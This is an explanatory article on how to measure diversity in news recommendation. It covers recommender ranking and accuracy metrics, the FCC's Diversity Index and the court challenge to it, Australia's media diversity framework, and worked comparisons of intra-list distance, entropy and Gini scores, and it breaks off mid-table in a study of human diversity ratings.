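# Measuring diversity in news recommendation: competing definitions and how mixed teams can choose and test a measure

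## What it means to measure the diversity of recommended news

A news recommender is software that selects and orders the articles a reader sees on a website, in an app or in a newsletter. Newspapers, public broadcasters and aggregators (services such as Google News that collect other publishers' articles) use recommenders because there is too much news for anyone to read. The BBC publishes about 200 items a day, and a reader who spent one minute on each would need more than three hours (Vrijenhoek, 2026, *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, doctoral thesis, University of Amsterdam). Editors used to make one selection for everybody, but a recommender can make a different one for each reader. Some people fear that readers will see only more of what they already like, while others hope that software could show them a wider range than a single front page can.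 Finding out which happens at a particular publisher requires a measure of how diverse the recommended articles are.

### How a recommender ranks articles

*Personalized News Recommendation*, a survey of the field by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), describes the usual sequence. When a reader opens the site, the platform draws a small set of articles from its whole stock. This set, called the candidate pool, contains the articles the recommender can choose from at that moment. The recommender scores each candidate for that reader, sorts the candidates by score and displays the top of the list. The platform then records what the reader clicks and updates its profile of the reader for the next visit.

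One way to produce the score is content-based recommendation, which compares each candidate article with what the reader has read before. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, describe a version that runs on POPROX, a research platform that emails subscribers a personalised daily selection of Associated Press articles. A model converts each headline into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that headlines with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compresses the embeddings of all the headlines a reader has clicked into one embedding that represents the reader. The system scores a candidate by multiplying the reader's and the article's embeddings position by position and adding up the results, so articles that resemble the reader's past clicks score higher. Higley and colleagues suspect that a single embedding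 per reader favours some topics over others and works poorly for people with several unrelated interests.

Collaborative filtering, the other classic method, can ignore the text and rely on the behaviour of similar readers. If people who clicked many of the same articles as Anna also clicked a report on a hospital closure, Anna's score for that report goes up. But a new article has no clicks yet, and it may be out of date by the time it has collected enough. Many recent systems therefore combine the two methods.

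Working systems also add ingredients that have nothing to do with the individual reader. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, report on the recommender at Aftenposten, a large Norwegian newspaper. It gives every article four scores between 0 and 100 and weights them as follows:

score = 0.4 × popularity + 0.2 × recency + 0.2 × past click rate + 0.2 × personal relevance

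The personal part comes from collaborative filtering, and the recency part includes a news value that journalists set when they publish. An article with scores of 80, 60, 50 and 90 would get 32 + 12 + 10 + 18 = 72. Editors place the first four articles by hand, and three or four more further down the page. They also decide which articles enter the candidate pool, under rules that guarantee, for example, a minimum number of opinion pieces. These choices therefore determine much of the page's variety before any scoring. *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) makes the same point about recommenders in general, noting that if the candidates are all alike, reordering them cannot make the list diverse.

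### Scoring a recommender on past clicks

Researchers usually test a recommender on a log of past visits rather than on live readers. The log shows which articles were on the screen and which ones the reader clicked. Researchers hide the clicks, have the model rank the articles, and check how high it ranks the clicked ones. *EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) provides such a log from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, with nearly 38 million records from 1.1 million readers.

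Accuracy metrics score a ranking by where the clicked articles appear in it. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly picked clicked article ranks above a randomly picked unclicked one. Mean reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first clicked article, averaged over all visits. Normalised discounted cumulative gain gives credit for every clicked article, with less credit for lower positions, and divides the total by the best possible total. On the Ekstra Bladet data, a random order had an AUC of 49.98 on a scale of 0 to 100. Ranking articles by their total clicks, without personalisation, scored 59.70, and the best single model scored 88.64.

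Suppose that a reader, Jonas, has clicked almost nothing but football for a month. Today's pool holds 50 articles, ten of them about football, and he clicked three of those ten. One recommender puts the ten football stories at the top, with the clicked ones in positions 1, 2 and 4. The three clicked and 47 unclicked articles make 141 pairs, and this recommender orders 140 of them correctly, so its AUC is 99.3. Its reciprocal rank is 1, the maximum. A second recommender mixes other articles in with the football, including a report on the city budget and an interview with a nurse, and the three clicked articles are in positions 1, 4 and 8. It orders seven pairs wrongly and its AUC is 95.0, so the first recommender scores higher on accuracy.

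The metric can't establish that Jonas simply wants football, because the log contains only his clicks on articles that a person or an earlier algorithm chose to show him. If the site never displayed the budget report, Jonas could not have clicked it, and a recommender that would have shown it gets no credit. Wu and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of testing on old data. They also warn that ranking by relevance alone tends to return articles like those the reader has already clicked.

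A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to the mix of articles it will recommend. Kruse and colleagues took two models from the same team, with AUC scores of 88.64 and 88.05, and had each recommend articles to 200,000 readers from the same set of 250 new articles. The first model drew 13.0% of its recommendations from the "news" category and 31.0% from sport, while the second drew 45.7% from news and 13.1% from sport. Kruse and colleagues ran each model only once, so the exact shares might differ on another run, but a publisher who compared only the models' accuracy would miss how much their mixes of articles differed.

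### Turning the idea into a number

Measuring diversity alongside accuracy starts with an operationalisation, which means turning an abstract concept into something one can observe and count. For example, "the list is diverse" might become "the ten articles come from at least five sections of the newspaper". Jonas's football list fails this test because all its articles come from one section.

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. A count of sections captures the range of subjects fairly well, but it is a poor measure for an editor who wants readers to meet opposing arguments. Five articles from five sections could all repeat the government's case for the same budget, while two articles from the politics section could contradict each other. The count would be accurate in both cases, but it would not show whether the articles disagree. Validity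 therefore depends on the concept someone has in mind, and "diversity" can refer to quite different ones.

### Source, content and exposure diversity

Communication researchers have long separated three meanings of diversity. *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity* (Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues, 2020) credits the division to a 1999 article by Philip Napoli, a scholar of media policy. Source diversity is the range of owners, outlets or producers that supply news. Content diversity is the range of topics, people, viewpoints and styles within the news on offer. Exposure diversity is the range of news that audience members are shown or read.

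If a country has ten newspapers owned by ten companies, and all ten print the same news-agency report on a rail strike, source diversity is high and content diversity is low. If another country has a single public broadcaster that carries the agency report, an interview with a driver, a column by an employer and a commuter's complaint, source diversity is low and content diversity is higher. Jonas may see none of this coverage in either country. The agency case is realistic. Loecherbach and colleagues cite two automated text comparisons that found the same content in several publications.

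Researchers also use the same label for different things. Another much-cited article, by Voakes and others (1996), uses "source" for the people journalists quote. Two researchers can therefore both report on "source diversity" when one has counted newspaper owners and the other has counted ministers and trade unionists.

Napoli split exposure diversity into a horizontal part, how the whole audience spreads over the available news, and a vertical part, how varied one person's reading is. If half a city reads only left-wing papers and the other half only right-wing ones, horizontal diversity is high and vertical diversity is low. What readers are shown also differs from what they read, and Holzleitner and colleagues measured the two separately. For about a month, they compared Aftenposten's old ranking, which was the same for everyone, with the new one, which included the personal score, in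 two random groups of about 28,000 subscribers each. They used the Gini index to measure how evenly articles were spread across the newspaper's sections. The index is 0 when every section gets an equal share and close to 1 when one section gets nearly everything. With personalisation, it fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for articles shown and by less, from 0.552 to 0.542, for articles clicked.

The share of displayed articles that readers clicked rose in the same test, from 52.4% to 60.1%, so personalisation does not have to narrow the news. The result is probably partly due to the comparison, since a ranking led by popularity shows everyone the same articles, and partly to the editors' control of the pool. It also concerns only newspaper sections, and a Gini index over sections cannot show whether Aftenposten's readers met more viewpoints.

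### Two reviews of what researchers have measured

Loecherbach and colleagues reviewed how different disciplines define and measure media diversity. They searched three databases for journal articles whose title, abstract or keywords combined a news-related word with a word such as "diversity", "pluralism", "serendipity" or "filter bubble", and kept those from social science, law and computer science. Two people independently screened a sample of 100 and agreed closely on which to include. The final set had 206 articles from 1999 to 2018, 147 of them empirical and 59 theoretical. For each article, the team recorded whether it defined diversity, which aspects of diversity it covered and, if it was empirical, how it measured diversity.

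A review of 206 articles found "little to no overlap" between the concepts and the operationalisations used in different fields. Of the articles that mentioned diversity or pluralism, 78% of the theoretical ones defined it, compared with only 54% of the empirical ones. Empirical researchers seldom used the work of legal scholars and political philosophers on what diversity is for. Computer scientists tended to define diversity as the output of the formula they used to measure it. Of the 206 articles, 142 looked only at the news on offer and 40 only at what audiences received. Automated methods appeared in 26, and about half of the computational studies reported no check that the method measured what it was supposed to measure.

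Most empirical studies measured what Loecherbach and colleagues, following earlier work, call variety, which is the number of kinds of item. Fewer measured balance, which is how evenly the items are spread over the kinds, and fewer still measured disparity, which is how different the kinds are from one another. Two lists of ten articles on sport, politics and culture, one split 8, 1 and 1 and the other 4, 3 and 3, have the same variety but different balance. Shannon entropy, a common measure of balance, is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the categories, where p is each category's share of the list. It is 0.92 for the first list and 1.57 for the second, and the highest possible value with three categories is 1.58. These values would be the same if the categories were football, handball and tennis. Most people would call those lists less diverse, but only a measure of disparity would show the difference.

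Loecherbach and colleagues also found that many researchers assumed, usually without saying so, that more diversity is better. Only three articles discussed where diversity should stop, for instance whether a list should include science denial for the sake of variety.

The review covers only journals, so it probably undercounts work by computer scientists, who publish much of their research on recommendation in conference proceedings. That gap is unlikely to explain its main finding, because a second review found similar disorder within a single discipline. In *News diversity reconsidered*, Joris and colleagues (2020) counted 43 different dimensions in communication scientists' conceptions of news diversity. They describe the result as "academic cherry-picking" and trace the variety to differing assumptions about what news media should do for democracy.

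If that diagnosis is right, technical refinement will not produce one correct measure. Bengani and colleagues cite an audit of Apple News in which three outlets supplied over 45% of the stories in the automated "trending" section, and they ask readers who dislike such figures what the numbers ought to be. Anyone who designs a measure of news diversity, whether a regulator or a newspaper's data team, has to decide what should vary, compared with what, and for what purpose. These choices determine how Jonas's ten football stories are judged. The list almost perfectly matches his own reading over the past month, so a publisher whose purpose is to satisfy him can be content. But it is badly lopsided compared with the day's pool, where one article in five was about football, and a public broadcaster with a duty to inform him about the city budget would have to call it a failure.

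## Two regulators: one index in the United States, six indicators in Australia

In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, devised a formula called the Diversity Index to identify markets where a few owners controlled most of the news. Federal law required the FCC to review its ownership rules every two years and to repeal or change any that no longer served the public interest. One rule barred a company from owning a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same market, and another restricted joint ownership of radio and television stations. The FCC wanted to replace both with limits that would apply only in the markets the index identified.

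The goal was viewpoint diversity, meaning that people in a given town could find a range of perspectives in their media. The FCC's *Broadcast Ownership Rules, Cross-Ownership of Broadcast Stations and Newspapers* (2003), the official notice of the decision, lists this as one of five kinds of diversity, but it uses some terms differently from Napoli. It uses "outlet diversity" for the number of independently owned firms in a market, which Napoli counts under source diversity. The FCC used "source diversity" for the range of companies that produce programmes, and decided not to pursue it as a goal.

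The FCC measured viewpoint diversity through ownership because owners choose what their outlets carry. It had asked for evidence that ownership affects viewpoint and found that the evidence, "although not conclusive", supported the link on balance. It added that keeping ownership dispersed would be prudent anyway, because owners can influence public debate even if their coverage shows no obvious slant.

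The FCC (2003) explained, in a summary released with the rules, that the index measured the availability of outlets and left out the views they expressed. Examining the coverage itself would have been more direct, but the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government interference with speech, and an agency that graded stations by their opinions would have risked violating it. As a result, the ten papers with the same report on a rail strike would count as ten voices.

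### Squared shares, survey weights and equal outlets

The formula comes from competition law. American antitrust agencies judge mergers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is a firm's share in per cent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000. A higher score therefore means more concentration, so a high Diversity Index indicates low diversity. The FCC borrowed the antitrust thresholds too. It called a market below 1,000 unconcentrated, one between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated, and one above that highly concentrated.

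Squaring gives large firms extra weight, which a simple count of firms can't do. *Prometheus Radio Project vs. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the Third Circuit appeals court's ruling on the new rules, includes a comparison that shows this. A market with two firms at 30% each and eight at 5% each has ten firms, like the equal market above, but its score is 2,000. If the two big firms merge, the score rises to 3,800, and if two small ones merge, it rises only to 2,050. In general, a merger of firms with shares a and b raises the score by 2ab, because (a + b)² is larger than a² + b² by that amount.

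To use the formula for news, the FCC had to define a "share" of a town's viewpoints. It began with a Nielsen survey of 3,136 people, who named the sources they had used in the past seven days for local news and current affairs. The FCC dropped magazines, which few people named, and scaled the other answers to total 100%. Television received 33.8%, newspapers 28.8%, radio 24.9% and the internet 12.5%. The FCC then divided newspapers into dailies (20.2%) and weeklies (8.6%), and the internet into cable connections (2.3%) and all other connections (10.2%). It used the same weights for every town in the country.

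Within each medium, the FCC ignored usage and gave every outlet an equal share. If a town had eight television stations, each got an eighth of the television share, even if it broadcast no news. The internet was an exception because nobody could count its outlets in the same way. The FCC's worked example has just two internet "owners", one for each type of connection. If one company owned outlets in several media, the FCC added up its shares before squaring them, so that the score would reflect the company's combined influence.

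The published example mistakenly allots 80.3% of the newspaper share to dailies and 29.7% to weeklies, which adds up to 110%. The court's opinion gives 70.3% for dailies. Using that figure lowers the example town's score from 738 to about 675.

### A merger in an invented town

Suppose a town called Carrow has five television stations, ten radio stations, one daily newspaper and one weekly, all with different owners. Its index works out as follows.

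| Medium | Weight (%) | Outlets | Share of each outlet (%) | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television | 33.8 | 5 | 6.76 | 228.5 |
| Radio | 24.9 | 10 | 2.49 | 62.0 |
| Daily newspaper | 20.2 | 1 | 20.20 | 408.0 |
| Weekly newspaper | 8.6 | 1 | 8.60 | 74.0 |
| Internet by cable | 2.3 | 1 | 2.30 | 5.3 |
| Internet, other connections | 10.2 | 1 | 10.20 | 104.0 |
| **Carrow** | **100** | | | **882** |

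Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same score, here about 11. The daily newspaper accounts for nearly half of the score because it is the only one in town.

Now suppose the daily buys a television station. Its share becomes 20.2 + 6.76 = 26.96%, which squares to 726.8. The squares of the two separate shares added up to 453.7, so the index rises by 273 to 1,155. Carrow moves from "unconcentrated" to "moderately concentrated", equivalent to a market with fewer than nine equal owners.

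The FCC scored real markets this way, including every market with up to five television stations and samples of larger ones, and then calculated the average effect of various mergers. Markets with five stations averaged 911, and the merger of a newspaper and a television station added 223. The FCC used the results to write three sets of rules, which it called Cross-Media Limits. Markets with three or fewer television stations had average scores above 1,000, and the FCC banned all combinations of newspapers, radio and television there. In markets with four to eight stations, it allowed some combinations and banned others. It set no cross-media limits in markets with nine or more. The rules would have allowed Carrow's daily to buy the station.

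### Why the appeals court sent the rules back

Groups opposed to media mergers, among them the community radio group Prometheus Radio Project, challenged the rules as too loose, while broadcasters and newspaper owners challenged them as too strict. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit suspended the rules, then ruled on them in June 2004. In such cases, a court reviews whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation for its choice, not whether it chose the best policy, and strikes down decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". All three judges upheld the FCC's power to limit cross-ownership and accepted the HHI as a starting point, but two of them found that the agency had not justified how it used the formula.

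The court objected to including the internet in the index when the FCC had left out cable television. The agency excluded cable because people who told the survey that they got local news from cable were probably watching ordinary local stations through a cable. The internet raised the same doubt. In the survey, 18.8% of people named it as a source of local news, but they weren't asked which websites they used. Other evidence before the FCC showed that 62% of internet users got local news from newspapers' websites and 39% visited television stations' websites. The FCC's own examples of independent online voices, Salon and the Drudge Report, covered national news. The court told the agency to drop the internet or give a better reason for keeping it.

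The internet affects the score more than you would expect from its 12.5% weight. If Carrow's internet share is divided proportionally among the other media, the town starts at 1,009 instead of 882, already over the first threshold. The newspaper's purchase then adds 357 points instead of 273.

The FCC had defended including the internet in its index partly by pointing to the "virtual universe" of information online, including the websites of councils and civic groups. The judges replied that a city hall with a website is not a media outlet, because media outlets bring news together in one place and judge what is interesting or important. Publishers now share those jobs with news recommenders, so by this definition the company that runs a recommender could be a voice in its own right, which the index had no way to count.

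The equal shares did worse in court. New York had 23 television stations, so each received 4.3% of the television share. After weighting, Dutchess Community College's station had 1.5% of the city's viewpoints, more than the 1.4% held by the New York Times Company, which had a daily newspaper and a radio station. The judges wrote that accepting this would require them "to abandon both logic and reality". The FCC had argued that current ratings are a poor guide to future influence because audiences move around and stations can change format. But it had used current habits to set the weights for each medium, and it had no evidence that outlets often changed their news output so drastically. It had also worried about having to decide which programmes counted as news, but the judges pointed out that its survey had avoided this by asking people where they got their local news.

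Equal shares ignore how much of the audience each outlet reaches, as Carrow shows. Suppose the five television stations attract 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% and 0% of the local news audience, and the last is a college channel that carries no news. The town scores 1,070 before any merger when these audience shares replace equal ones. If the daily buys the leading station, the score rises by 683 to 1,753, just short of "highly concentrated". If it buys the college channel, the score does not change. The FCC's method adds 273 points in both cases.

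The court also found that the FCC's limits did not follow from the index. In markets with five television stations, a company could combine a newspaper, a television station and half the radio stations one owner could normally hold, which raised the average score by 393. It could not combine a newspaper with two television stations, although that raised the average score by only 376. The majority called this a "glaring inconsistency" and held that the FCC's failure to explain it was arbitrary and capricious. A better formula would not have answered this objection, because it concerned how the FCC used the scores to set limits.

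Finally, the FCC had told the public it was considering a new metric, but it never published the Diversity Index for comment before adopting it. The judges thought outside scrutiny might have exposed the flaws, and advised the agency to seek comment on any replacement.

### The case for deferring to the agency

Chief Judge Anthony Scirica dissented on these points, arguing that the majority had replaced the agency's judgement with its own on a question that has no exact answer. The Supreme Court had already described diversity as an elusive concept that is hard to define, let alone measure. Congress had left such judgements to the FCC, which could use its regular reviews (by then every four years) to correct the index as better data arrived. He wrote that setting a weight for each medium was "as much art as science", and he considered 12.5% for the internet reasonable because more than 70%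 of Americans were online. The delay also kept in force older rules that the FCC had found inadequate.

Scirica defended equal shares because the FCC wanted to make a wide range of viewpoints available, not to regulate which ones were popular. He quoted the economist Bruce Owen, who argued that unpopular new ideas may be the most important ones for the future, so a measure of diversity should give every source the same weight. Scirica also thought it sensible to use survey data to weight the different media and equal shares for the outlets within each one, because a radio station can switch from classic rock to all news but can't become a television station.

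The two sides disagreed here about the purpose of the index. Equal shares, regardless of audience size, make sense if the index is meant to guarantee dissenting voices an outlet, but audience has to count if the aim is to stop any one owner from dominating what people hear. The FCC had claimed something of both purposes, since it described the index as built on how Americans actually use media. The college channel is a problem even for a measure of availability, because the channel offered no local news.

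Scirica also argued that the index was only a tool to inform the agency's judgement. The Department of Justice's 2005 petition to the Supreme Court, *FCC v. Prometheus*, repeated this argument and described the index as a picture of typical markets that was never meant to measure particular ones. This would excuse an odd result in New York, but it is a weaker answer to the majority's observation that the FCC had identified no basis for its limits other than the index.

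On the day of the ruling, the FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, complained that the court had set "near impossible standards" for numerical limits (FCC, 2004). Critics outside the court thought the index had deeper problems. Marcus, in *Media Diversity And Substitutability*, a 2007 law journal article, argued that even proof of independent local news sites would not justify looser ownership limits, because there was no conclusive evidence that people used the internet in place of broadcast news. He noted that the FCC itself had ruled out streaming audio as a substitute for radio, because people listen to radio on the move, where they mostly could not get online. Smartphones have since removed that obstacle, and any weights taken from a survey of media habits will go out of date in the same way.

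Marcus also cites a 2004 FCC working paper, which estimated that local ownership of a television station adds almost five and a half minutes of local news to a half-hour broadcast. If that is right, who owns the stations matters as well as how many owners there are. Two local families could sell their stations to two distant chains without changing the Diversity Index.

The FCC later funded research on news content, which its index had left out. In a study for one of the agency's ownership reviews, the economists George and Oberholzer-Gee set out to develop measures of viewpoint diversity in local television news. The litigation went on for years, and in 2021 the Supreme Court upheld a later relaxation of the ownership rules even though the FCC had relied on imperfect data. That decision was closer to Scirica's idea of deference than to the 2004 majority's, but it did not repair the index.

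### Three pillars and six indicators in Australia

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, wanted to monitor the diversity of the country's news over many years rather than create a formula for permitting or forbidding mergers. Its Media Diversity Measurement Framework has three pillars, which match Napoli's source, content and exposure diversity with a few additions. Source diversity also covers news distributors, content diversity also covers the demographic groups that the news reflects, and exposure diversity also covers which sources audiences trust and rely on most.

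Six indicators across these pillars supply the data. One covers the companies and public bodies that control news outlets, and another covers the outlets themselves. Others cover news content and how Australians get their news. ACMA publishes separate interactive data for each indicator and does not combine the six into a score.

ACMA also developed its framework much more openly than the FCC developed its index. It published its first research in 2020 and held a public consultation in early 2023. That August it advised the government on how to put the framework into practice, and the government accepted the recommendations on 12 December 2023. In 2024 ACMA consulted stakeholders again and narrowed the scope and main parameters. The process took five years from the first paper to the first report, which would be too slow for an agency with a legal deadline. But it let critics object to the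 definitions before anything depended on them, an opportunity the American judges thought the public had not been given.

The first report, *News media in Australia: 2025 report*, came out in March 2025 and used data that ACMA and other organisations already held. ACMA will publish a written report in the series every two years, the next in 2027, and update the data every year. The May 2026 update covered most of the indicators and corrected a problem with the data on the ABC and SBS, Australia's two national public broadcasters. As a result, the number and make-up of the brands and outlets attributed to them differ from those in the 2025 report. Outlet totals also depend on whether a broadcaster's regional station, website and news channel are counted as one outlet or three.

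Content is harder to monitor, since it doesn't appear in ownership records and people can read only a small sample of a country's news. Work on the framework has included a trial of a Media Pluralism Classifier Tool. A classifier is a program that assigns each text to a category, such as its topic or whether the story is local. Viewpoints are harder to classify than topics. Any such tool needs to be checked against human readers before its counts can be relied on much.

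The check matters even when a regulator only wants to follow trends. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of local stories and wrongly labels 5% of all other stories as local. If 10% of stories are local, the measured share will be 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%. If the true share then drops to 8%, the measured share will be 6.4% + 4.6% = 11%. The true share has fallen by 20%, but the measured share has fallen by only 12%. A regulator that knows the two error rates can correct for this.

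The exposure pillar is the most relevant to news recommenders, but it measures sources. Jonas, the football reader, and a neighbour who reads only politics might use the same newspaper's app, and a measure of sources would treat them as identical. Neither the American index nor this part of the Australian framework can show what an algorithm picks from within one outlet. A publisher needs data on individual articles for that.

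### What a single score adds and what it hides

ACMA keeps its indicators separate, so it doesn't have to say how much one kind of diversity is worth in terms of another. Suppose the number of companies controlling a country's news falls from ten to eight, a drop of 20%, while the average person goes from using 2.5 news sources to three, a rise of 20%. An index that weights ownership at 70% and exposure at 30% will fall by 8%, but it will rise by 8% if the weights are reversed. More data about the news can't settle which weights are right, because they express a judgement about what matters. The FCC's 12.5% weight for the internet came from a survey, but it also depended on a judgement that use in the past week was the right measure.

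Separate indicators also limit an error to the measures that use the faulty data. The correction to the ABC and SBS data affected two of the six indicators. It would have changed a combined score, and readers would have had to work out whether the change reflected Australian news or only the correction.

The drawback of six indicators is that they don't settle what to do. When some go up and others go down, a minister can quote the ones that improved and an opponent the rest. Simple counts also miss differences that the American formula captured well. If Carrow's daily buys a television station, the number of companies controlling Carrow's newspapers and stations falls from 17 to 16. The count falls by the same amount if the daily buys a single radio station instead. The Diversity Index rises by 273 in the first case and by 101 in the second, because it adds up one owner's influence across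 several media.

A middle course is to set a minimum for each indicator and treat a fall below any one of them as a failure. The regulator would not have to decide how much, for example, a gain in viewpoints offsets a loss of owners. This test is stricter than an average, since a wide range of topics could not make up for a town having only one newspaper owner. The regulator would have to justify each minimum, and the FCC failed to justify its limits for markets with four to eight television stations.

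## Intra-list distance, the usual measure in recommender research

Researchers who build recommender systems usually measure diversity by intra-list distance, the average dissimilarity between all pairs of items in a recommended list. They rarely count owners or outlets. Intra-list distance works inside a single newspaper's app, where ownership figures don't help. But the score depends heavily on how one chooses to measure the dissimilarity between two articles.

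### From repetitive results to a formula

Intra-list distance came from systems that answered a request by finding the closest matches in a catalogue. Around 2001, researchers began to argue that the closest matches are often too similar to each other to be useful. For example, a traveller who asks for a cheap week in Spain might get five flats in the same building. *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations* (Jesse, Bauer and Jannach, 2022) traces the practice of averaging the similarity of every pair of items to a 2001 paper by Bradley and Smyth.

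Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005) popularized the idea as intra-list similarity in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*. Their example was a customer who has bought many books by Hermann Hesse and is recommended five more. Each book is a good guess, but the list ignores the customer's interest in historical novels and travel. They therefore picked a new top ten from the recommender's 50 best candidates. The method keeps the first book, then fills each place by combining a candidate's original rank with its rank for dissimilarity to the books already chosen. They tested it on 361,349 ratings and in an online study with more than 2,100 people. Average accuracy fell, but people were more satisfied with the lists.

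Ziegler and colleagues added up the similarities of all pairs, so longer lists tended to get higher totals. Ten books make 45 pairs and five books make only ten. Most researchers now use an average. Vargas and Castells (2011), in *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems*, give the standard formula for intra-list distance, or ILD:

ILD(R) = [1 / (n × (n − 1))] × Σ d(i, j), for all i and j in R with i ≠ j

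R is the recommended list and n is the number of items in it. i and j are any two different items in the list, and d(i, j) is the distance between them, usually 1 minus their similarity. Σ stands for the sum of these distances, which counts each pair twice, as (i, j) and (j, i). The sum therefore has n × (n − 1) terms, and dividing by that number gives the average distance. If distances run from 0 to 1, so does the score, and a higher score means a more diverse list.

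Vargas and Castells saw two faults in this formula. It ignores the order of the list and whether the user wants any of the items. They presented it as a special case of a more elaborate formula, which gives less weight to items further down the list and to items the user is unlikely to enjoy. They showed the second fault on one million film ratings, where 50 films drawn at random from a standard recommender's top 500 scored higher (0.728) than its top 50 (0.716). With the weight for enjoyment alone, the standard recommender scored 0.047 and the random selection 0.012.

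That fix suits films better than news. A publisher would have to estimate enjoyment from clicks, and Jonas has clicked on almost nothing but football. So the report on the city budget would count for very little in his score, even if it made the list much more varied.

### Two lists about a rent cap

Suppose the invented town of Carrow is arguing about a plan to cap rents. The recommender at its daily paper can fill four places with either of these lists.

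| Place | Mixed-voices list | Topic | Mayor list | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayor defends rent cap | Politics | Mayor defends rent cap | Politics |
| 2 | Landlords attack rent cap | Politics | Mayor praises rent cap | Economy |
| 3 | Tenants welcome rent cap | Politics | Mayor explains rent cap | Housing |
| 4 | United win cup final | Sport | United win cup final | Sport |

Four articles make six pairs. The simplest distance is 0 for two articles with the same topic label and 1 for two articles with different labels. In the mixed-voices list, the three pairs of politics articles score 0 and the three pairs that include the football report score 1, so the average is 3/6 = 0.50. In the mayor list, every pair scores 1, so the average is 1.

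The distance can also be computed from the text. A real system would compare whole articles, but headlines are enough to show the arithmetic. The distance between two headlines is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct words that appear in both. "Mayor defends rent cap" and "Landlords attack rent cap" share two of six words, so their distance is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. "Mayor defends rent cap" and "Mayor praises rent cap" share three of five, so theirs is 0.40. The football headline shares no words with the others, so its distance from each is 1. Averaged over all six pairs, the mixed-voices list scores (3 × 0.67 + 3 × 1) / 6 = 0.83, and the mayor list scores (3 × 0.40 + 3 × 1) / 6 = 0.70.

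Shannon entropy uses only each topic's share of the list, not comparisons between pairs of articles. The mixed-voices list has shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. The mayor list has four shares of 0.25, so its entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four topics.

The Gini index, which Holzleitner and colleagues used at Aftenposten, also starts from the number of articles per topic:

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 × k² × m)

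Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the numbers of articles on two topics, k is the number of topics and m is the average number of articles per topic. The mixed-voices list has 3, 0, 0 and 1 articles on the four topics. The differences, with each pair counted twice, add up to 20, so the list scores 20 / (2 × 16 × 1) = 0.625. The mayor list has one article on each topic and scores 0.

| Measure | Mixed-voices list | Mayor list | More diverse list |
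|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-list distance, topic labels | 0.50 | 1.00 | Mayor |
| Intra-list distance, headline words | 0.83 | 0.70 | Mixed voices |
| Entropy over topics | 0.81 | 2.00 | Mayor |
| Gini index over topics (lower is more even) | 0.625 | 0.00 | Mayor |

### Why the measures disagree

Stirling (2007) argues in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* that diversity always combines variety, balance and disparity, the three properties that Loecherbach and colleagues looked for in their review. Each is necessary, but none is enough alone. In his example, twenty species of beetle are less diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals.

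The mayor list has more variety and better balance, with four topics of equal size. But it has little disparity, because three of its topics hold nearly the same article. Entropy and the Gini index can't register this, since they treat every two topics as equally different. Intra-list distance can, provided that d(i, j) contains the information. With yes-or-no topic labels it doesn't, and the formula becomes a relative of the one the FCC borrowed from competition law:

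ILD = (1 − sum of squared topic shares) × n / (n − 1)

For the mixed-voices list this is (1 − 0.5625 − 0.0625) × 4/3 = 0.50, as before.

Even measures that use only variety and balance can disagree, because they weight the two differently. For example, one list of ten articles might be split evenly between two topics, while another has seven articles on one topic and one on each of three others. Intra-list distance with topic labels is slightly higher for the even split (0.56 against 0.53), but entropy is higher for the lopsided list (1.36 against 1.00) because it gives more weight to the extra topics.

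Stirling also warns that variety and balance depend on the choice of categories. If Carrow's editors relabelled the three politics articles in the mixed-voices list as local government, business and housing, the list's entropy would rise from 0.81 to 2 without any change to the articles. The Gini index has a related weakness. The list's score falls from 0.625 to 0.25 if the calculation leaves out topics that don't appear in the list.

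Stirling's formula combines all three parts by multiplying the distance between two categories by the share of each and adding up the results over all pairs. If every article counts as its own category, with a share of 1/n, the result is intra-list distance times (n − 1) / 2n. The extra factor matters when lists differ in length. Two articles with nothing in common have an intra-list distance of 1, and so do ten, but Stirling's formula gives 0.25 for the two and 0.45 for the ten because the longer list has more variety. He doubts that any single index could combine the three parts in a uniquely correct way, and recommends varying the weights to see how much the result depends on them.

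### Whether people notice the difference

The list with more voices scored higher on headline distance, but only because different speakers happened to use different words. If "Mayor praises rent cap" became "Mayor scraps rent cap", the mayor list would still score 0.70. So it makes sense to ask whether a distance function matches human judgement.

Jesse and colleagues tested this with films and recipes. They recruited crowd workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept the 531 of 791 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw three lists of seven items and, among other things, rated how diverse each list was from 1 to 5. The researchers generated recommendations for ten random users of a public dataset, then picked the list with the least similar items, the one with the most similar items, and one in the middle.

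They ran four studies, using each of two kinds of distance for both films and recipes. One distance was based on rating patterns, so two films were close if the same people tended to rate them alike. The other was based on descriptions, using genres for films, and ingredients and cooking instructions for recipes. The average diversity ratings were as follows.

| Study | People | Least similar items | Middle | Most similar items | Significant difference? |
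|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, rating patterns | 223 | 4.05 | 4.12 | 3.17 | Yes |
| Recipes, rating patterns | 195 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 | No |
| Films, genres | 55 | 4.09 | 4.11 | 3.82 | No |
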